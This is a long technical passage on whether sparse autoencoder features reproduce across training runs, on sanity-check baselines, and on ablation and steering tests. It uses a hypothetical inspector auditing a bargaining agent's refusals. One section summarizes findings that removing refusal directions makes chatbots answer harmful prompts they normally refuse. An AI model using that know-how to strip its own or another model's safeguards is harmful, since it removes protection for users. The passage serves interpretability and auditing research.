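The gain is much smaller in absolute terms, because the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents. At $k = 40$, the ordinary SAE had 16,384 live latents, of which about 330 (2%) were shared. The penalized SAE had 1,699, of which about 600 (35%) were shared, so the number of shared latents roughly doubled. The ordinary SAEs were also unusually unstable. In Lim and colleagues' smaller dictionaries for the same model, 64% of latents were stable without any weight penalty, though that test matched only the decoders.

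Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one. If they are right, the penalty mainly automates the choice of a smaller dictionary. An inspector would have to check that the low-offer latent is among those that remain.

The authors of the archetypal reanalysis have a remedy of their own. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the encoder row $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ of every latent to satisfy

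$$e_i \cdot d_i = 1$$

This makes sense when only one latent contributes to an activation. If the activation is $3d_i$, the encoder should return 3, and without a bias it does so only if $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$. Standard training often leaves a large group of latents whose encoder and decoder vectors are almost unrelated.

The constraint improved reconstruction in most comparisons and nearly eliminated dead latents, without requiring more training compute. On Gemma 2 2B, it also made separate runs agree more throughout training. Some of that increase in agreement may come from having fewer dead latents. The constraint doesn't prevent absorption. In the worked example with "starts with S" and "short", both latents satisfy it exactly, no matter how complete the absorption is.

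One can also change how the loss measures reconstruction error. The usual loss gives little weight to directions in which activations vary little, and runs may disagree most in these directions. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave them more weight, the share of unstable features fell, but so did the explained variance, and substantially. Their ReLU SAEs showed much the same trade-off.

Another option is to change the training text. Gerasimov and colleagues describe FaithfulSAE, a method that Cho and colleagues proposed in 2025. It trains the SAE on text that the language model itself generated, because text from elsewhere may be unlike anything the model learned from. Cho and colleagues found that this improved agreement between seeds. It could also help the inspector and the third party avoid arguing over which text to use, since both can generate text from the same weights. But they would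 need to prompt the agent to negotiate, because its ordinary output may contain hardly any low offers.

### Better codes and duplicate latents

Choi and colleagues suspect that the poor codes from a one-step encoder push the dictionary in different directions in different runs. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation $x$, it searches for the values $z$ that solve

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz - b\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

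where $b$ is a constant term. To undo the shrinkage from the L1 penalty, the method keeps the same active latents and refits their values without it. It then updates the dictionary. A further penalty discourages latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

Nelson and colleagues found that a slower search lowered the overlap between runs on Pythia, but they applied it to finished dictionaries. Choi and colleagues use the search throughout training in their method, ConSDL, so the dictionary can adapt to it. They compared ConSDL with six existing designs on two vision models and two small language models, at three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. The average cosine between matched decoder directions was 0.84, and the average correlation between matched latents' values was 0.78.

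These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six other designs, but only 1.9% (for directions) and 13.3% (for values) above the best competitor on each measure. ConSDL therefore mainly improves agreement on when latents fire and how strongly, which helps an inspector who has to read the latent's value on an offer. It reconstructed about as well as the other designs, but its search slows training, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

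ConSDL also tends to split concepts. On the vision model CLIP, a ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five similar latents for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The low-offer latent might likewise become several narrower ones. Two inspectors could each find all of these in their own dictionaries, but switching off any one of them would leave the others active.

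Choi and colleagues also trained versions of ConSDL with some parts removed. These are the results on CLIP, with 12,288 latents, of which roughly 110 to 130 were active at a time:

| Version | Cosine of directions | Correlation of values | Duplicate latents | Usable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 9,270 | 25% |
| Search and refitting | 0.85 | 0.70 | 5,564 | 55% |
| Search and similarity penalty | 0.70 | 0.49 | 56 | 100% |
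| Full method | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1 | 100% |

Choi and colleagues abbreviate the correlation of values as MCC, which differs from Song and colleagues' PW-MCC, a measure of decoder directions. The plain search scores higher on MCC than the full method (0.72 versus 0.66), but three quarters of the plain search's dictionary consists of duplicates.

One-to-one matching can't correct for duplicate latents when both dictionaries contain them. Suppose each run has 100 latents. Both runs find the same 10 features and give each one 7 latents. The other 30 latents in each run represent 30 different features that the other run missed, and their best cosine is 0.2. The 70 copies can all be paired one-to-one with a cosine of 1, so the average is 0.76, even though the runs share only 10 of their 40 features. If we keep one latent per feature, the average drops to 0.40.

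The versions in the table differ in more than their duplicates, so the table doesn't show how much of the 0.72 comes from duplicates. Choi and colleagues checked this more directly by removing the duplicates from the version with search and refitting. Its cosine score fell, while the full method's score stayed high. Duplicates don't guarantee a high score, though. On Pythia, the plain search produced 2,144 duplicates and 9,767 dead latents, but its correlation was only 0.17.

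In Fel and colleagues' comparison, the largest cosine between two features in the same dictionary was 0.973 for the archetypal SAE and 0.728 for TopK. This suggests that the archetypal dictionary had at least one pair of near-copies, but we would have to count the pairs to know how many there were.

### Combining several runs

An inspector who trains several SAEs to estimate the probability that a latent reappears can also combine their dictionaries. The simplest way is bagging, which Gadgil, Lin and Lee proposed for SAEs in 2025. In the plain version, as Gerasimov and colleagues describe it, the inspector trains the SAEs independently and joins all their latents into one large dictionary.

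Bagging can recover features that a single run would miss, but it also creates many duplicates, because a feature found by every run appears once per run. It also makes a match more likely, because each latent has more candidates. In Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs, about 42% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in a given second dictionary, while about 65% had a match in at least one of the other eight. Comparing a dictionary with a bag of eight would therefore raise the match rate by more than half without making any latent more reproducible.

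Gerasimov and colleagues reduce the duplication by going through the latents of all the runs in order and dropping any whose cosine similarity with a latent already kept is 0.7 or more. They then estimate how often each remaining latent reappears across the runs, use the 16,384 most frequent ones to initialize a new SAE, and train it briefly, for about 2 million tokens.

On GPT-2, this greatly reduced the share of unstable features while keeping the explained variance close to that of an ordinary TopK SAE. A modest number of source runs was enough. The new SAE scored slightly better on two standard tests, including one of how well a language model could explain its latents. It scored slightly worse on two others, including one of how well switching latents off removes an unwanted association (0.258 compared with 0.269).

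Of the methods so far, this one has the best balance of measured stability and reconstruction. One weakness for an inspector is that the selection favours features that most runs find, so it could discard a rare low-offer latent even if the agent's decision depends on it. The inspector can reserve a place for that latent but should then not count its presence in the pool as evidence of stability.

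Removing duplicates at a decoder cosine of 0.7 can also remove latents that do different things. In the worked example of complete absorption, the general latent and the specific one that takes over from it have a cosine of 0.707. If one run had learned both a general low-offer latent and one for known partners, the pool could lose whichever came second. An inspector should compare when two latents fire before treating them as copies.

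The third problem is that the selection uses noisy estimates of stability. With only a few source runs, some latents will match in all of them by luck and seem more stable than they are. The brief training also changes the latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that it made some features less likely to reappear, perhaps because less stable directions help reconstruction. The inspector should therefore measure stability after this training and on runs that did not contribute to the pool. Building two pools from separate sets of runs and comparing them would be a stronger test.

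One can make SAEs agree during training instead of combining finished dictionaries. Mutual Feature Regularization, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains several SAEs in parallel and penalizes them for learning different features, on the theory that features found by several runs are more likely to be real. Brzozowski and Chung point out in *Aligned Training* that using two SAEs doubles the training compute.

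The penalty might well improve the features, but SAEs trained together with it are no longer independent, so their agreement has the same weakness as agreement between SAEs that share a starting point. An inspector would have to train a second group of SAEs independently of the first and look for the low-offer latent there.

### What to choose and what to report

An inspector interested in one latent would do better to start with an ordinary SAE than to choose the method with the highest average agreement. A method could raise that average by dropping rare latents, and the low-offer latent might be one of them. The inspector can train the ordinary SAE on text with many negotiations until agreement between runs stops improving, and repeat this with several seeds and data orders. If the low-offer latent reliably reappears, the inspector doesn't need a special method.

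If it doesn't, pooling makes sense next, because the inspector already has the source runs and the extra training is short. ConSDL is worth trying on a small model, especially if the latent's direction reappears but its values differ between runs. Aligned training takes little compute, so it is reasonable to try in either case. A weight penalty is harder to justify unless a smaller ordinary dictionary doesn't give the same result. The inspector should choose the method before seeing which one gives the desired verdict, then use fresh runs for the final comparison.

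The agreement score needs several other facts beside it:

- What the runs shared, including starting weights, cluster centres, text and data order, and how similar the dictionaries were before training.
- The matching rule, the level expected by chance, and whether the inspector centred the activations.
- The number of live latents, the number of duplicates, and the score after removing the duplicates.
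- The number of matched features as well as the percentage, since a smaller dictionary can raise one while lowering the other.
- The reconstruction error on the negotiation transcripts, and the share of the agent's refusals on which the low-offer latent fires.

Suppose the inspector reports an agreement of 0.84. If the runs began from different weights, had no duplicates and kept the low-offer latent, the third party has reason to expect a similar dictionary. If three quarters of the latents were copies, as in the plain version of ConSDL, the same 0.84 would be a poor guide to how many features the third party will find. Li also recommends reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the network's output, alongside how many have a high decoder cosine.

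## Checking whether agreement means the feature is real

If the agreement score is high, the third party has reason to expect a low-offer latent in the next dictionary. But the agent may still not have a low-offer feature, because two runs can make the same mistake. Early SAE researchers did have grounds for treating agreement as evidence that features were correct. *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, a LessWrong post about some of the first SAE experiments, treats similarity to the features of larger dictionaries as an encouraging sign, because it had been a core indicator of correct features in toy models.

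Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers test SAEs in one of two ways. They either use artificial activations built from features they chose, which lets them check whether the SAE finds those features, or they give a real network's activations to a deliberately weakened SAE and see whether it still passes the usual tests.

### Correct features that fail to match

Song and colleagues made artificial activations by adding up directions from a known list. They could then score each dictionary twice, once against the true directions and once against another run. The second score is PW-MCC, the average cosine under one-to-one matching, and the first uses the same formula. These are the results for TopK SAEs:

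| Dictionary | True features | Latents | Score against the truth | Score between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About the same |
| Spare capacity | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too small | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When the dictionary has spare capacity, the runs agree much less than their accuracy would suggest, because several latents can fit one true feature about equally well and the runs differ in how they use the extra ones. Song and colleagues call this "selection ambiguity".

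Suppose there are two true features at right angles and each SAE has three latents. One run learns the first feature twice and the second once, and the other run does the reverse. Both runs have learned both features, so each scores 1 against the true features, because that comparison counts only the best two latents. But one-to-one matching between the runs has to pair a copy of the first feature with a copy of the second, which gives a cosine of 0 and lowers the average to 0.67. Similarly, an inspector might find two low-offer latents in one run and one in the next. One of the two would have no counterpart, even though both are correct.

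The small dictionary's score of 0.75 is misleadingly high because it is an average over only the 80 latents and their partners. It leaves out at least 720 true features that have no partner.

Song and colleagues conclude that PW-MCC is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy on real networks. In their tests, the two scores rose together during training, and PW-MCC was a practical lower bound on accuracy. Accurate runs should agree because two latents close to the same true direction are also close to each other. If each has a cosine of at least 0.93 with that direction, each is within 22 degrees of it, so the two are within 44 degrees of each other, which is close enough to match at a threshold of 0.7. Therefore, if a latent's nearest neighbour in another run has a cosine below 0.7 with it, either the latent is inaccurate or the other run has no accurate version of it.

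Agreement between two latents doesn't prove that the feature is real, since both can point in the same wrong direction. These three tests were unlikely to produce such a case, because Song and colleagues picked the active features at random and nothing in the data would lead every run to the same error.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues set a harder test, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 of them active at a time. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

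When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the activations contained enough information to identify them. The other three types learned different dictionaries that still reconstructed the activations fairly well.

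In the second test, some features fired on 6% of activations and others on about three in a million. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

A dictionary that finds only 9% of the features can still get a respectable score by approximating the rest, because with this spread of frequencies the most common 9% account for about 59% of all firings. A low-offer feature that hardly ever fires would be in the other 91%.

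These features also fired independently of one another, which real ones don't. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some of the features tend to fire together, and 10,880 of the total belong to trees in which a child feature fires only when its parent does. None of the five SAE types they trained recovered the features perfectly, even though every feature was a direction by construction, as SAEs are designed to handle.

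They also found that the matching pursuit SAE improved its reconstruction by using the small overlaps between true directions, without learning the directions themselves. Its step-by-step search is more flexible than an ordinary encoder. Something similar may have happened with the five-step encoder that Nelson and colleagues tested, which had the lowest error on real activations and the least similar dictionaries.

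The two groups disagree about which SAE type is best. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, despite reconstructing poorly. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last of four, with a mean maximum cosine of 0.31 to 0.38, and TopK came first, with 0.64 to 0.83. The two groups used different settings and different measures of recovery, so it would be unwise for an inspector to choose an SAE type from either ranking alone.

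### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues turned the test around. They trained SAEs in which part of the dictionary could learn little or nothing, and compared them with ordinary ones. There were three such baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder rows, so chance decides which inputs excite each latent. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
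- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and may adjust them, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After every training step, the procedure moves any direction that has strayed too far back to the limit.

They trained all versions on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, and scored them on three common tests. The interpretability test measures how well a language model can predict from a latent's label whether the latent fires. Sparse probing measures how well the best single latent detects a concept such as a profession. Causal editing tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

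The baselines came close on all three. They scored 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for trained SAEs. But each of these figures comes from whichever baseline did best on that test. No single baseline kept up on everything, as the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
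|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for one-latent probing, and in 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

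Some of the closeness between the scores comes from the tests themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one finished SAE from the same layer of Gemma five times. On one-latent probing, two single scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the 0.03 gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which makes their scores more reliable than single ones. Chanin also found that the standard test of removing an unwanted association can give lower scores the longer an SAE trains. The pooled dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, but the difference is probably too small to mean anything.

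The editing test has a different weakness. Its score averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The test could hardly distinguish the trained SAEs from the baselines at that layer, because even the trained SAEs scored barely higher than an edit that did nothing.

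The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a true feature is almost certainly close to a right angle with $r$, and the latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. The best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these latents have practically no chance of lining up with a given feature. That is right for an exact match, but it leaves a lot of room for learning part of one.

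Their own results fit this reading. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. The score was 0.562 when the same kind of random directions were fully fixed. The frozen decoder's probing score is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary this large, some latents will track a concept by chance.

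Retraining with different seeds would reveal both kinds of frozen decoder. Two soft-frozen latents that are as close to the same feature as their constraint allows have a cosine of only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ with each other, and fully frozen directions agree only at chance level. But if two fully frozen decoders share a seed, every cosine is 1, even though neither run learned the directions.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and don't conclude that SAEs are useless. That seems about right, since a good score on these tests doesn't show that a particular latent is real, but trained dictionaries still do better most of the time.

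### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Another control randomizes the language model but not the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. In a third, they used the models from before training.

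They then trained TopK SAEs on each version, had a language model explain 100 latents per SAE, and tested the explanations. In many settings, especially in larger models, the explanations for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. The scoring method can still produce low scores, since they fell to near chance when the researchers fed a trained model a fresh random vector for every token.

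Latents from random networks tended to fire on one token or a few. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. A language model can easily explain a latent that fires on only one token, so a simple latent can get an excellent score.

Heap and colleagues suggest how a random network could produce such latents. Suppose the text already gives the network inputs that are sparse sums, $x = Dz$. A random weight matrix $W$ turns them into

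$$Wx = (WD)z$$

If a layer's input is a sparse sum of feature directions, multiplying it by a random weight matrix gives a sparse sum with the same coefficients and new directions. An SAE could therefore recover features of the text from an untrained layer. Toy experiments suggest that random networks may also make activations sparser, but they leave open whether this matters more than the sparsity already in the input.

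A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* summarized replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought the method of generating explanations was partly responsible for them. Heap and colleagues themselves claim only that average explanation scores can't show whether SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

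In one test, agreement between runs distinguished a trained network from a random one better than explanation scores did. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds on the activations of a trained GPT-2 and a randomly initialized one. With the trained network, a large share of features stayed stable over a wide range of cosine-similarity thresholds. With the random network, that share fell sharply, leaving most features unstable, although some explanations still scored highly. They call the random-network comparison a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent brain activity in a dead fish.

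This is good evidence that stability in GPT-2 depends on something the network learned, but it comes from one architecture, and the control may be weak. Heap and colleagues found that networks with noise on the scale of the trained weights resembled trained networks more than freshly initialized ones did, so the stability test is worth repeating with that kind of noise. The result also concerns the dictionary as a whole, so an individual stable latent could still merely track a token, such as the percent sign in an offer.

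### How every run can make the same mistake

More seeds help only with errors that vary from seed to seed. All the runs minimize the same loss, usually on the same text, so if a distorted feature lowers that loss, every run may learn the same distortion.

Absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs, is the clearest example of how runs can agree on a latent that doesn't match the real feature. Suppose the low-offer latent doesn't fire for three kinds of partner, each of which has its own latent. Under complete absorption, the low-offer latent's encoder row is $f_1 - f_2 - f_3 - f_4$, the low-offer direction minus one direction for each kind of partner, and its cosine with $f_1$ is only 0.5. If two runs both reached this solution, their encoder rows for this latent would have a cosine of 1 with each other. The latent would pass every matching test and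 have a reappearance probability of 1, but it would miss the low offers from all three kinds of partner.

Hedging in a small dictionary can cause the same problem, because every run would tilt its low-offer direction towards rudeness by about the same amount.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features of an SAE trained on all of the data and those of another trained on a random fraction of it become identical as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes, among other things, that training finds the best solution and that all best solutions have the same features, which means it assumes identifiability. Even then, the two SAEs agree only on whatever minimizes the loss, so if the best solution contains absorbed latents, both SAEs will end up with them.

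None of these results show how often runs agree on a wrong feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark could help measure this, because its features form hierarchies, the true features are known, and they already train SAEs from five seeds per setting. One would count the latents that agree closely between runs but have low accuracy. Comparing different types of SAE on a real network would be a weaker test, since they all favour sparse solutions and could therefore make the same mistakes.

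### Controls for the inspector

The inspector can't look up the agent's true features, but a few controls would each catch a particular error:

- **Frozen baselines.** Train them on the same activations and give them the same tests. They catch a test that almost any large dictionary would pass.
- **A randomized agent.** Replace the agent's weights with noise of the same scale and look for a low-offer latent. This catches a latent that reflects the wording of the offers and nothing the agent has learned.
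- **Artificial activations.** Include a low-offer feature that is as rare as the real one and has special cases for particular partners. This catches SAE settings that miss or absorb such a feature.
- **The linear probe for low offers.** It catches exceptions that all the dictionaries share.
- **Rebalanced text.** Retraining on text where low offers and rudeness vary separately catches a latent that mixes them.
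- **Repeated scoring.** Score the same dictionary several times. This catches differences that are only noise.

The artificial test is a sensible place to start, because an SAE for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one GPU. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train each SAE on a real model, so three baselines with three seeds each would take about 108 hours of training.

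They recommend looking at the gap on each test separately rather than treating the baselines as a single pass or fail. Suppose the low-offer latent identifies low offers with 90% accuracy. If the best latent in the frozen-decoder baseline reaches 88%, that accuracy is weak evidence that the SAE has found the agent's own low-offer direction. If the best one reaches only 60%, the evidence is much stronger.

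## Testing whether the feature controls the decision

A low-offer latent that beats every baseline may still play no part in the refusal. To find out, the inspector has to change the latent and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Removing a feature and adding it

Ablation removes one feature's contribution from the activation and lets the rest of the network run. If latent $i$ has the value $f_i(h)$ and the direction $d_i$, the changed activation is

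$$h' = h - f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Steering adds the direction instead, at a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i$$

Patching gives the latent the value it had on another input. The inspector could show the agent an offer of 50% and set the low-offer latent to 6, its value on an offer of 20%. This keeps the change to a size that occurs in normal play, whereas steering can push the activation far outside the range the network has processed before.

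Some researchers ablate a direction $d$ of length 1 by removing everything that lies along it, which gives $h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$. The result can differ from subtracting only the general latent's contribution if a known-partner latent has absorbed part of the general one. On offers from known partners, subtracting that contribution changes nothing, while removing the whole direction takes out the "low offer" component that the known-partner latent supplies. But removing the direction also removes anything else along it, including part of the average activation, so a change in behaviour is harder to attribute to low offers.

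Another version encodes the activation, sets the latent to zero, and gives the network the SAE's reconstruction. The reconstruction differs from the activation even when no latent is removed, so the result should be compared with the agent running on the full reconstruction, not with the untouched agent. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the original activation avoids this problem because it leaves the reconstruction error in place.

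### Necessary, sufficient and the only route

A feature is necessary for a decision if removing it changes the decision, and sufficient if adding it produces the decision. These properties are independent. Suppose the agent also has a signal for small numbers in the text, and both this signal and the low-offer latent are active on low offers and silent on generous ones. Three possible rules would give the same refusals in normal play:

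| The agent refuses if | Remove the latent from a low offer | Add the latent to a generous offer |
|---|---|---|
| The low-offer latent is active | Accepts | Refuses |
| Either signal is active | Still refuses | Refuses |
| Both signals are active | Accepts | Still accepts |

Ablation alone would suggest that the latent plays no part in the decision under the "either" rule, and steering alone would suggest the same under the "both" rule. The inspector therefore needs both tests, and should also remove the two signals together if removing one has no effect.

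Even a latent that passes both tests may not be the only route to the refusal. The agent could handle offers phrased in words through a different part of the network. The network may also have backups that start working only after an ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which other attention heads increased their contribution when researchers removed important ones.

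Chatbot refusals show that a feature can be sufficient to produce a decision without being the only route to it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 groups of prompts, including harmful requests, questions too vague to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. Each direction is the average activation on prompts of that kind minus the average on harmless prompts. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them.

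Adding a direction computed from any one of the 11 groups made Gemma 2 9B refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts in a test set. Removing one had much less effect, turning at most 14.1% of refusals into answers on a shared set of harmful prompts that Gemma normally refused. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 groups turned 81.1% of those refusals into answers. In Llama 3 8B, the range was 14 to 39% for single-group directions, compared with 69.5% for the mixture. Results varied more in Qwen 7B, where one single-group direction reached 73.5%.

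The steered Gemma also refused at least 93% of the harmless prompts, which makes the steering result less impressive. A bargaining agent that refuses 20 coins after steering may be refusing everything. The inspector can check by asking the steered agent to summarize the contract. If it refuses that too, the intervention has triggered a general refusal and provides little evidence about how the agent responds to low offers.

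### Removing the same feature in two dictionaries

Suppose removing the low-offer latent stops the refusal, and the third party then trains another SAE, finds the matching latent and removes that one. Li tested whether two such ablations have the same effect, using the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP.

The experiment had three settings, each with five SAEs trained from different seeds. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each with its one-to-one match in the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the first latent and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output, then restored it, removed the match and recorded the change $\delta'$. The output error compares the two over 500 images:

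$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. For example, a pair just passes if removing the match produces a change in the same direction as the first and exactly half as large.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
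|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active latents per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Strong matches that fail | 208 (41%) | 281 (21%) | 226 (11%) |
| Latents that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

A strong match has both a decoder cosine and an encoder cosine above 0.7. Only strong matches passed, so the usual threshold is useful for ruling pairs out, but it is much less useful for accepting them. At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 strong matches had different effects. This may be partly because the SAEs in that setting were hardly sparse, with 552 latents active on each token. But the settings also differ in layer, model and dictionary size, so we can't isolate the cause from the table.

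Chance does not explain the passes. When Li shuffled the matches, giving each latent another latent's partner, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, either. The results depend somewhat on the limit of 0.25. At layer 6, the share that passes is 7.5% with a limit of 0.1 and 16.3% with a limit of 0.5.

To test whether feature splitting caused many of the failures, Li replaced the match with a weighted sum of the contributions of all the latents in the second SAE. This barely raised the totals, and at most 11 of the weak matches in any setting passed, so splitting is not the main problem. The test doesn't rule out a shared subspace, because fixed weights on each contribution can undo a split but generally can't undo a rotation.

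### Why a good match can still fail

Much of the difference between two ablations is already visible at the layer where they happen. On each token, the first latent contributes $z\,d$ and its match contributes $z'd'$, where $z$ and $z'$ are their values and $d$ and $d'$ are directions of length 1. Adding up the squared difference over all tokens gives

$$\sum \|z'd' - z\,d\|^2 = \sum z^2 + \sum z'^2 - 2\,(d \cdot d') \sum z z'$$

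Dividing by $\sum z^2$ gives what Li calls the layer error:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' values across tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the match's values divided by that of the first latent's. If the two latents are equally strong ($r = 1$), point in nearly the same direction ($c = 0.95$) and have similar values across tokens ($\rho = 0.90$), the layer error is $2 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.29$. This is above the 0.25 limit, although most studies would count the pair as an excellent match.

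The formula also shows how permissive the usual threshold is. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is lowest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. This is at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.866. If the low-offer latent's best match has a decoder cosine of 0.71, the layer error is at least 0.496 even if the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens.

Predicting a pass whenever the layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At DINOv2's layer 6, this check added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers. But one wrong prediction persisted on a new set of images. That pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, so the later layers had magnified a small difference. An inspector can use the layer error to screen candidates, but should run the full test on the one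 latent that matters.

These results come from vision models that turn images into vectors, not from language agents that make decisions. The match rates and the relation between the output error and the decision may be quite different for a bargaining agent. Two ablations that both stop the refusal could still fail the test because one of them also makes the agent's reply less polite.

A pair can also pass when removing each latent has a different effect on the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent refuses an offer with a probability of 95%, which is a log-odds of about 3. Removing the original latent lowers the log-odds by 4, and removing its match lowers it by 2.5. If we use the log-odds as the output, the error is $(1.5/4)^2 = 0.14$, so the pair passes. But the agent now refuses 27% of the time without the original latent and 62% of the time without its match. The inspector should therefore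 report the refusal rate after each ablation alongside the error.

### Many explanations can pass the same tests

Even if both ablations stop the refusal, the inspector may not have found the only explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether standard causal tests rule out all but one explanation, using networks small enough to check nearly every candidate.

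The network in their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, and found an average of 535.8.

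They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two candidate algorithms but found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

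As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but did not remove the ambiguity.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are far from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why. They also say that we may not need to choose between two explanations if both predict the network's behaviour and let us control it.

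That answer works for XOR because an inspector can test all four possible inputs, but an inspector can't test every negotiation. When two sides divide 100 coins, "refuse if the agent gets less than 40" and "refuse if the other side keeps more than 60" always give the same answer. If a mediator takes 10 coins, the agent gets 35 and the other side keeps 55, the first rule refuses the offer and the second accepts it. Having several explanations is harmless as long as they predict the same decision in the situation the agent will face.

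Makou and colleagues offer a more reassuring view of some of this variety. They studied five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of words, later sees its beginning again, and must supply the next word. They used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed. For each combination of model and word set, they used an automated method to extract three circuits, which are the connections between components that the model needed for the task. This gave 75 circuits in total.

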